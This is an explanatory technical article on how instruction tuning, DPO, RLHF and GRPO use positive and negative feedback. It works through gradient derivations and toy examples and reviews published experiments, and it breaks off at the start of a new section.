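# Instruction tuning, preference optimisation and the role of negative feedback

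## Training on demonstrations and training on comparisons

Instruction tuning and preference optimisation are two ways of turning a pretrained language model, which continues a text, into one that answers requests. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses demonstrations. Each demonstration pairs an instruction with a good response, and training raises the probability of that response. Preference optimisation uses comparisons. Each comparison contains two responses to the same instruction, with one marked as better, and training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. Developers usually apply both, with SFT first.

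SFT might seem to be preference optimisation with the worse responses removed. Whether that is right depends on what each method optimises, and therefore on how a language model assigns a probability to text.

### The probability of a whole response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the response so far, the network computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

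$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If training lowers the first logit to 1 and leaves the others unchanged, the probabilities become about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The second and third tokens become more probable, although their logits did not change, because the probabilities must sum to one.

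The probability of a complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that selects actions. These products shrink quickly as responses get longer. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of less than one in a billion. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of that response is about −21, and adding 1 to it multiplies the probability by about 2.7. As with single tokens, the probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one.

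### Demonstrations

SFT minimises the average negative log-probability of the responses in its dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the dataset. The loss splits into one term per token. At each position the network receives the prompt and the demonstration's earlier tokens, and training raises the probability of the demonstration's next token. Responses outside the dataset do not appear in the formula. They lose probability only because the demonstrated response gains it, and the formula does not distinguish an absurd response from one that is nearly right.

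*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, released with the data from every training stage. The SFT dataset for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model holds about 2.27 million examples. About 753,000 are mathematics problems from a single collection, which repeats each problem up to 16 times with different solutions. Another 467,000 are Python exercises, about 83,000 are prompts from real conversations with chatbots, about 90,000 concern safety, and only 290 concern the model's own identity. People wrote few of the responses, and most came from two other language models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The team then discarded solutions that broke off, programs that failed their tests and answers that ignored an explicit constraint in the prompt.

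Models trained on demonstrations also imitate features that nobody chose as worth imitating. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the same base models on two popular datasets: WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's models, and Alpaca, a synthetic set of mostly practical tasks. The researchers then asked the models 550 value-laden questions and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. On immigration, the average probability of a neutral answer from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose by 0.38 after training on WildChat but by only 0.01 after training on Alpaca, which instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues suggest this is because WildChat's responses came from GPT-3.5, which tends to give neutral and evasive replies. The datasets differ in many other ways, so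 the experiment does not isolate that cause, but neither has labels marking neutrality as good or bad, so the models picked up their stances by imitating the text.

### Comparisons

Each example in a preference dataset contains a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "winner" and "loser"). The judge may be a person, another language model or a mechanical rule. Comparisons are often cheaper than demonstrations, since judging a summary takes less skill than writing one. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) used GPT-4o to produce training data for school mathematics, at $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per preference judgement.

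To learn from such data, one needs an assumption about how judgements arise. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a judge preferring one response to another depends on the difference between the scores:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

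Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt does not change these probabilities. Comparisons therefore show which response is better but not whether either is good. The model also cannot represent circular preferences, in which most judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

The older way of using comparisons, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), begins by fitting a separate network, the reward model, to the judgements. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard recipe. The reward model is typically a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and training minimises $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. The language model then generates responses, the reward model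 scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over responses from the model in training, and it grows as the two models become less alike. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Without this penalty, the language model could start producing strange responses for which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or produce only a handful of high-scoring responses.

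Rafailov and colleagues found a way to drop both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their starting point is a known solution: for any reward $r$, the distribution that maximises the penalised objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. The divisor $Z(x)$ makes the results sum to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

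$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward, so the term cancels. For a model in training, the remaining term is the implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$. It can be defined for any model relative to any reference model. A response's implicit reward is positive if training has made the response more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less probable.

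Putting the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score yields the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d_\theta(y_w)-d_\theta(y_l)\,]\big),\qquad d_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The average is over the triples in the dataset, and $d_\theta(y)$ is the log-probability of a response under the model minus its log-probability under the reference model. The difference in square brackets is the margin. At the start of training the model and the reference are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss on each pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 8, the margin becomes 10. With $\beta=0.1$, the model's implied probability that a judge prefers the chosen response is then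 $\sigma(1)$, or 73%, and the loss is 0.31. The loss would be exactly the same if the log-probability of the chosen response fell by 5 and that of the rejected one fell by 15. Researchers call such a fall in the probability of the chosen response likelihood displacement.

In the ideal case, DPO and RLHF have the same solution. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, DPO's implicit reward can represent any preferences that the Bradley-Terry model allows. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue. The proof applies to an optimum, but a real run has a finite set of pairs and stops before reaching one, so the two methods can produce different models.

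### Who produces the responses

The responses used in these formulas can be on-policy, meaning sampled from the model as it trains, or off-policy, meaning written by people, other models or an earlier version of the same model. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build such data, explains that off-policy responses take little computing to reuse, but the model may be very unlikely to produce them, so training adjusts the probabilities of text it rarely generates. On-policy responses avoid this mismatch but require more computing because they have to be generated throughout training. In the reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, generation took about five times as much computing as the weight updates. DPO can use either kind of data. In Rafailov and colleagues' outline of the method, the reference model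 generates both responses in each pair, so the data are on-policy at the first step and become increasingly off-policy as the trained model changes.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) applies the SFT loss to on-policy data. The developer samples several responses to each prompt from the model being trained, discards the bad ones and runs SFT on the rest. The Olmo 3 team filtered part of its programming data in the same way, sampling up to 16 solutions per exercise and keeping those that passed a set of automatic tests. However, the solutions came from QwQ-32B rather than the model being trained, so the data was off-policy.

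Policy-gradient training, the family to which PPO belongs, keeps the bad samples and gives every sample a number called the gradient coefficient. Ettinger and colleagues used a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to one prompt, scores each response and subtracts the group's mean score. If two of eight attempts at a mathematics problem are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a coefficient of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The update multiplies this coefficient by the gradient of the response's log-probability, which is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the log-probability fastest. This makes right attempts more probable and wrong ones less probable. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every coefficient is zero, and the team removed such groups from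 training. They also dropped the KL penalty, which they found unnecessary for stability.

### Negative feedback and negative terms

Negative feedback is information that a particular response is wrong, unwanted or worse than another. A negative term is a part of the training objective that directly lowers the probability of a response. The two tend to occur together, and DPO has both. SFT on demonstrations written by an expert has neither, apart from any negative feedback implicit in the expert's choice to discard some drafts.

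RFT shows that a method can use negative verdicts without a negative term in its loss. In the example of eight attempts, RFT and GRPO start from the same samples and the same verdicts. RFT deletes the six failures, so its loss contains only responses to make more probable. GRPO keeps the failures and gives them negative coefficients in its objective. These coefficients are negative only because GRPO subtracts the mean score. With raw scores of 1 and 0, the failures would have a coefficient of zero and only the two successes would move the weights, as in RFT. A developer can also use a verdict without a negative term by having someone correct the faulty response and training on the correction, or by fitting a reward model to the pairs and using it to select good responses for SFT.

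A negative term can also work with very little feedback. For the DPO stage of Olmo 3's reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues took each chosen response from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and each rejected response from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion. No judge compared the two. The team filtered the chosen responses but deliberately left the rejected ones unfiltered, so some of them may well be correct. A response was labelled "rejected" because the smaller model wrote it, and the evidence that it is worse is that the smaller model is generally weaker.

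An experiment that compares SFT on demonstrations with DPO on pairs changes two things at once, since the DPO run has information that the SFT run lacks and also uses it differently. If DPO does better, either difference could be the reason. RFT is a useful third arm because it uses the verdicts on responses to choose what to train on, but does not train against the rejected ones.

### The usual order

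Most published recipes run SFT first and then preference optimisation, reinforcement learning or both. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model went through all three: two passes over the 2.27 million demonstrations, one pass of DPO over up to 200,000 pairs, and reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. Automatic checkers and a language model scored the responses during reinforcement learning. These stages take less time than the training before them. For the 32-billion-parameter version, pretraining and its extensions took about 47 days on a large cluster, and everything afterwards took about nine.

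Ettinger and colleagues also tested the sequence with stages left out. On a subset of their benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.1 after SFT alone, 72.7 after SFT and DPO, 71.9 after SFT and reinforcement learning, and 74.1 after all three. The figures come from single runs, so gaps of one or two points deserve some caution. DPO raised the score on a programming benchmark from 67.8 to 75.1 but lowered the score on following precise instructions from 77.9 to 75.9. Reinforcement learning more than recovered that loss.

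Starting with SFT can be worthwhile even if comparisons are cheaper to collect than demonstrations. Raghavendra and colleagues varied the split of a fixed number of examples between SFT and DPO, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. Below about 1,000 examples, using them all for SFT gave the best results. With more examples, the best mixtures leaned towards preference data, but dropping SFT entirely hurt performance, most of all in mathematics. The base model often answered a word problem with a bare number or phrase. DPO on 10,000 pairs produced some step-by-step working but did not establish the required format, whereas moving less than a tenth of the examples to SFT improved accuracy on a set of school problems by 15 to 20%. They attribute this to DPO discouraging large departures from the reference model, which without SFT is a base model that rarely shows its working. Consistent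 with that explanation, a smaller $\beta$, which weakens the penalty on departures, helped a little.

The order is a convention, though. *Olmo 3* includes a line of models that received reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, with no SFT stage. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes inside models, lists the stages of the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 8B as SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final round of alignment. Developers treat SFT and preference optimisation as separate tools that they can combine in different ways, but this does not settle how much the underlying methods differ.

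This leaves three questions open. The first is whether removing the rejected response from a preference objective leaves SFT or something else. The second is what rejected responses add. Ettinger and colleagues saw their model get worse when they continued SFT on the chosen responses alone, but improve when they paired the same responses with inferior ones. The third is what a model loses if its developers only show it what to do.

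## What remains of a preference objective when the rejected response is deleted

The rejected response helps determine both the direction and the size of a DPO update. Deleting it may remove one of these influences or both, and the results differ. The two influences appear separately in the gradient of the loss.

### The gradient of the DPO loss

Write $m$ for the margin, $d_\theta(y_w)-d_\theta(y_l)$, so that the loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$. The derivative of $\log\sigma(u)$ is $1-\sigma(u)$, which equals $\sigma(-u)$. The loss therefore changes with the margin at a rate of $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. The margin depends on the weights only through the two log-probabilities of the model in training, because the reference model is frozen and its terms have a gradient of zero. Multiplying the two parts gives

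$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Training moves the model's parameters against the gradient, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The bracket gives the direction of the update and the factor in front gives its weight. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight is 0.05 at the start of training, when the margin is 0. It falls to 0.027 at a margin of 10 and to 0.005 at a margin of 30. At a margin of −30, meaning the model has come to favour the rejected response, the weight is 0.095. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as weighting each example by how wrongly the implicit reward orders the pair.

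The gradient coefficients of the two responses are equal and opposite, $+\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ for the chosen response and $-\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ for the rejected one. Every token in a response has the same coefficient, so training pushes down a correct opening sentence in a rejected response with the same weight as the mistake that follows it.

Since the SFT loss on a response is $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the bracket is also a difference between two SFT gradients. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision*, use this fact to connect the two methods in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In the notation used here, they write the DPO gradient as

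$$\frac{1}{m}\big[\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w)-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_l)\big]$$

The bracket is right, but the coefficient $1/m$ should be $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. Their appendix starts from the correct loss, $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, but differentiates it as if it were $-\log(\beta m)$. At the start of training the margin $m$ is zero, so $1/m$ is infinite, while the correct coefficient is $\beta/2$. On a pair that the model orders wrongly, $1/m$ is negative, so an update that used it would make the rejected response even more probable. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), also on vision-language models, derives the gradient by the chain rule and obtains the positive coefficient. Zhu and colleagues' main inference, that continued SFT lacks the gradient of the rejected response, depends only on the bracket, so the correction does not affect it. The inference does not settle whether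 that missing gradient explains their experimental results.

### Deleting the rejected response from the update

Suppose a developer strikes the rejected response's gradient from the bracket and leaves everything else alone:

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

In code, this means treating the log-probability of the rejected response as a constant during differentiation. The update then has no negative term and points in the same direction as SFT on the chosen response. Its weight still depends on the rejected response through the margin.

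For example, the chosen response in each of two pairs might have gained 2 in log-probability relative to the reference model, again with $\beta=0.1$. If the rejected response in the first pair has lost 8, the margin is 10 and the weight is 0.027. If the rejected response in the second pair has gained 5, the margin is −3 and the weight is 0.057. The second chosen response counts for about twice as much, only because the rejected response paired with it has become more probable. This is SFT that gives more weight to examples where the model still leans towards the worse response. It has no negative term but still uses negative feedback, because computing the weights requires the rejected responses.

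### Deleting it from the loss

A more thorough deletion removes the rejected response before differentiation. The loss and its gradient become

$$\mathcal{L}_{+}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,d_\theta(y_w)\big),\qquad \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{+}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta\,d_\theta(y_w)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

Training with $\mathcal{L}_{+}$ does not require rejected responses in the dataset. *GAW-PO* (2026) describes a method that interpolates between DPO and this loss by multiplying the log-ratio of each token in the rejected response by a weight between 0 and 1. The method is ordinary DPO if every weight is 1, and would reduce to $\mathcal{L}_{+}$ if every weight were 0. In practice the weights vary from token to token, because the method aims to soften the penalty on tokens whose suppression seems to harm the preferred behaviour.

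Deleting the rejected response from the loss also removes the mechanism that allows likelihood displacement. As *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out, a model can lower the DPO loss just by making the rejected response less likely. With $\mathcal{L}_{+}$, any fall in the probability of the chosen response raises the loss on that example.

The weight now depends on how far the chosen response's log-probability has risen above its value under the reference model. It starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks as the log-probability rises. Because no probability can exceed 1, a response with a log-probability of −21 under the reference model can gain at most 21. With $\beta=0.1$, its weight can fall from 0.05 to no lower than about 0.011. A response that starts at −200 can gain up to 200, so its weight can fall almost to zero.

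This fading pulls the model mildly towards the reference model. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the dataset contains each equally often. The optimum for SFT is to give each response a probability of 0.5. With $\mathcal{L}_{+}$ and $\beta=1$, the optimum is about 0.62 and 0.38. The second response is then more likely than under the reference model, so it gets less weight than the first, which keeps the optimum closer to the reference probabilities. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimum is about 0.52 and 0.48, close to that of SFT.

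Wang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *UFT*, trained models with a near relative of this loss. They pass the implicit reward of a demonstration through the sigmoid and penalise the squared distance from 1:

$$\big[\sigma\big(\beta\,d_\theta(y)\big)-1\big]^2$$

The gradient is again the SFT gradient times a positive weight, here $2\beta\,\sigma(\beta d)\,\sigma(-\beta d)^2$, which starts at $\beta/4$ and shrinks faster than the weight in $\mathcal{L}_{+}$. Trained on 20,000 instruction examples, Mistral 7B averaged 64.25 on one set of six benchmarks with this loss and 63.17 with SFT. Almost all of the difference came from one school mathematics test, where the model scored 45.57 with this loss and 39.65 with SFT. On another six benchmarks, the averages were 30.09 and 29.87. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average with this loss was 0.28 higher than with SFT on one set and 0.17 lower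 on the other.

Wang and colleagues credit the gains to a KL term that keeps the model close to the pretrained one, but their loss on demonstrations has only the fading weight and no separate KL term. With their setting of $\beta=0.01$, the weight fades slowly, and a response that has gained 50 in log-probability keeps about 70% of its initial weight. They also tuned the learning rates separately and chose different values. The small, mixed differences are about what one would expect from two nearly equivalent objectives.

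### Letting β go to zero

To obtain SFT itself, the weight has to stop changing. For small $\beta$, the loss without the rejected response expands as

$$-\log\sigma(\beta d)=\log 2-\frac{\beta d}{2}+\frac{\beta^2d^2}{8}-\dots,\qquad d=d_\theta(y_w)$$

The first term is a constant. The second is $\beta/2$ times the SFT loss, plus a constant from the reference model. The third penalises large movements away from the reference model, and it shrinks faster than the second as $\beta$ falls. For a gain of 10, the third term is a quarter of the size of the second when $\beta=0.1$ and a fortieth when $\beta=0.01$. Subtracting $\log 2$, dividing by $\beta/2$ and letting $\beta$ go to zero leaves the SFT loss plus a constant that does not affect training.

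Before the division, the weight on every example approaches $\beta/2$, which goes to zero. A larger learning rate makes up for this. Common optimisers such as Adam already divide each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a constant factor has little effect on their updates.

In this sense, SFT is preference optimisation with the worse responses removed. In the limit of small $\beta$, the DPO loss without its rejected term becomes the SFT loss on the chosen responses, up to scale and a constant. At an ordinary value of $\beta$, each example's gradient still points in the SFT direction, but the examples no longer have equal weight. The equivalence is only between objectives, since this training, unlike the usual SFT stage, starts from the reference model and uses only the chosen responses from the preference pairs. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) makes the further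 claim that SFT is a special case of learning an implicit reward, which needs a separate argument.

The small-$\beta$ limit gives SFT only if the rejected response has already been deleted. With both responses, the loss for small $\beta$ is approximately $\log 2-\beta m/2$, so the limit is the SFT loss on the chosen response minus the SFT loss on the rejected one, with a constant weight. This difference has no lower bound, because a model can keep reducing it by driving the probability of the rejected response towards zero. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version of DPO without the changing weight can make the language model degenerate. In DPO, the changing weight restrains the negative term, but SFT can do without it because an SFT loss cannot fall below zero.

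### A worked example with three answers

The effect of the deletions on the direction of an update is easiest to see with single-token answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A is right, B is a near miss and C is some other wrong answer. The model gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

For a softmax, the gradient of an answer's log-probability with respect to the logits has a simple form: 1 for the answer's own logit and 0 for the others, minus the current probability of each answer. For A this is

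$$(1,0,0)-(0.3,0.5,0.2)=(0.7,-0.5,-0.2)$$

An SFT step on A with a step size of 1 adds these numbers to the logits. The probabilities become 0.56, 0.28 and 0.15.

A pair step, with A chosen and B rejected, uses the difference between two such gradients. The probabilities appear in both gradients and cancel, leaving $(1,0,0)-(0,1,0)=(1,-1,0)$. With a weight of 1, the step produces probabilities of 0.68, 0.15 and 0.17.

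The pair step looks much more effective against B, but it is also longer, at 1.41 in logit space compared with 0.88 for the SFT step. The table includes a pair step shortened to the length of the SFT step.

| | A (right) | B (near miss) | C (other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| SFT step on A | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Pair step, A over B | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Pair step, same length as SFT | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

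When the two steps have equal length, the difference between them is modest. SFT raises A slightly more but also lowers C considerably, while the pair step lowers B slightly more and leaves C almost unchanged. Most of the pair step's apparent advantage came from its length, which in practice depends on $\beta$, the margin and the learning rate.

All three deletions replace the direction $(1,-1,0)$ with $(0.7,-0.5,-0.2)$ and differ only in how far they move along it. Deleting the rejected response removes the push aimed at B, but SFT still lowers B because the probabilities must sum to one. It lowers B's logit more than C's because B is currently more probable. The calculation doesn't depend on B being wrong, so SFT on A would lower B by the same amount if B were a second correct answer missing from the dataset.

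The normalisation also changes the probabilities of answers outside the pair. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that a DPO step leaves a response's probability unchanged if the preference data could never contain that response. In the example, training on A and B leaves C's logit unchanged but lowers C's probability from 0.20 to 0.17.

*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that the gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, and concludes that updates grow as a response becomes rarer. They do, but the size of the negative push is limited because the gradient of the probability shrinks along with the probability. In the same example, the gradient entry for B's own logit is one minus B's probability, so it is 0.5 now, would be 0.99 if B's probability fell to 0.01,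 and cannot exceed 1.

Zhu and colleagues likewise conclude that DPO is biased towards rejection, since the loss is usually more sensitive to the rejected response's probability ratio than to the chosen one's. This is true of derivatives with respect to the ratios, but the loss is equally sensitive to the two log-probabilities. Any imbalance in the final model must therefore come from how the network's weights determine those log-probabilities. The three-answer example is too simple to show this because it treats each logit as independent. In a real network, all responses share weights, so a step that raises the probability of one response can also raise the probability of others that resemble it.

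### Rejected responses that cancel on average

Pan and colleagues also show that DPO can come close to SFT with the rejected response still in the loss. In their setting the chosen responses are fixed in advance, perhaps written by people or by a stronger model, and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the model in training. They prove that, for small $\beta$,

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big)$$

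The reason is an identity about sampling. If a model samples responses from its own distribution, the average gradient of their log-probabilities is zero:

$$\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

In the three-answer example, the model would draw A as the "rejected" answer 30% of the time, B 50% and C 20%. The downward steps, averaged in those proportions, leave every logit unchanged. For small $\beta$ the weight is almost constant, so the negative term also averages to nearly zero and the positive term remains. The KL penalty comes from the remaining variation in the weight, which is larger for sampled responses whose probability has risen more relative to the reference model, so those responses are pushed down harder.

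Pan and colleagues tested the prediction on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already undergone SFT. They took the best of five responses to each prompt, as scored by a reward model, and compared further SFT on those responses with DPO against fresh samples. The starting model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation. Training with about 41,600 prompts from UltraFeedback raised the score to 35.8 with SFT and 37.6 with DPO. Across five benchmarks and two datasets, the gap between the methods never exceeded 1.8 points, and Pan and colleagues call the results nearly identical. However, DPO was ahead in nine of the ten comparisons, so it may still have a small advantage.

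The result depends on where the rejected responses come from. When the same team used fixed pairs, with the best response chosen and the worst rejected, DPO scored 62.2 on TruthfulQA, compared with 57.1 for SFT and 58.0 for DPO with fresh samples. The theorem also doesn't involve judging quality, so a "rejected" response may be good, as in Olmo 3's pairs.

If a judge kept only the wrong samples, the average update would no longer be zero. In the example, lowering B and C in proportion to their probabilities moves the logits by about $(0.30,-0.21,-0.09)$, which is three sevenths of the SFT step on A. When several answers are right, the same update raises all their logits in proportion to their current probabilities. With on-policy data and a constant weight, punishing errors therefore moves the model in the same direction, on average, as rewarding successes. Individual batches can still differ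 considerably because they contain only a few samples.

Pan and colleagues' analysis of the optimum leads to a different kind of equivalence. If the chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

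When $\beta=1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, this optimum reduces to $\pi_w$, which is also the optimum of SFT on the chosen responses. At commonly used values of $\beta$, between about 0.03 and 0.1, the two optima differ greatly. If the reference model is the one in the example and the chosen answers are A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, SFT would end with a probability of 0.8 for A. DPO with $\beta=0.1$ raises the ratios to the tenth power, so its optimum gives A practically all of the probability. A small $\beta$ therefore brings the loss without rejected responses closer to SFT but moves the optimum for fixed pairs further from imitation.

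### Gradient coefficients across methods

The comparison extends beyond DPO. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, the report on a mathematical language model that introduced GRPO, write the gradients of several methods in one form:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{J}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}c(x,y,t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

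Here $\mathcal{J}$ is an objective to maximise, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response and $c$ is the gradient coefficient. The methods differ in where the responses come from, where the judgements of them come from and how those judgements are converted into $c$.

| Method | Source of responses | Source of judgement | Gradient coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Fixed dataset | Human selection | 1 |
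| RFT | SFT model | Rule that checks the answer | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| Online RFT | Model in training | Rule that checks the answer | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| DPO | SFT model, in pairs | Human preference, or a rule in mathematics | $+\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ if chosen, $-\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ if rejected |
| PPO | Model in training | Reward model | Advantage $A_t$ |
| GRPO | Model in training | Reward model | Advantage relative to the group, plus a KL correction |

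The advantage in PPO estimates how much better a response was than expected, based on a separately trained value function. GRPO replaces this function with a comparison between samples. Its KL correction for each token is $\beta(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta-1)$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Shao and colleagues used $\beta = 0.04$. At that value, the correction adds 0.04 to the coefficient of a token that is half as probable as under the reference model, and subtracts 0.02 if the token is twice as probable.

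The DPO entry in the table follows from the standard loss. Shao and colleagues use a variant that averages the log-ratios over the length of each response. They write a separate coefficient for each token and leave out the factor $\beta$, but differentiating their objective gives a single coefficient for the whole pair, with $\beta$ in front.

Setting the negative coefficients to zero generalises deleting the rejected response from the update, and the result has the same peculiarity. In the earlier GRPO example, each of the two successes in eight attempts had a coefficient of 0.75. With seven successes, each would have 0.125. Deleting the failures doesn't change these coefficients, so a success on the hard problem still counts six times as much as one on the easy problem, whereas RFT gives both a coefficient of 1.

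The effect of training depends on the source of the responses as well as their coefficients. By the sampling identity, subtracting the same number from the score of every on-policy response leaves the average update unchanged. GRPO with scores of 1 and 0 therefore has the same average direction as Online RFT on any one prompt, apart from the KL correction and the division by response length, even though only GRPO has negative coefficients. Subtracting the mean can still make the updates less noisy. Shao and colleagues found that GRPO outperformed Online RFT on two mathematics benchmarks and attributed this to its varied positive and negative coefficients. However, their GRPO runs also used graded scores from a reward model, while Online RFT used only right or wrong, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of negative coefficients. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) also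 treats SFT, DPO and GRPO in one framework, but concentrates on how an update on one response changes the model's predictions for others.

Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) derive SFT from GRPO in *S-GRPO*, a paper on training vision-language models. They reduce the group to one response, take that response from the dataset, remove the KL penalty and replace the advantage with the raw reward $r$. The objective is then the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ times $r$, where $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ is the model just before the update. For small changes, this ratio is approximately $1+\log\pi_\theta-\log\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$. Dropping the constants and setting $r=1$ leaves $\log\pi_\theta$, which SFT maximises.

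The algebra is correct, but GRPO with one sample becomes SFT only if the advantage is replaced with the reward, which removes the comparison with the group's mean. Yan and colleagues define the advantage as the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation plus a small constant. In a group of one, the mean is the response's own reward, so the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

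Yan and colleagues propose a method that keeps the comparison. When every sampled answer in a group fails, they replace one with the correct answer from the dataset and give it a reward of 1. In a group of eight, the correct answer then has an advantage of about 2.65, and each of the seven failures has an advantage of about −0.38. Training pushes the model toward the correct answer, as SFT does, but also directly away from seven of its own wrong answers.

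## Whether instruction tuning learns a reward, as preference optimisation does

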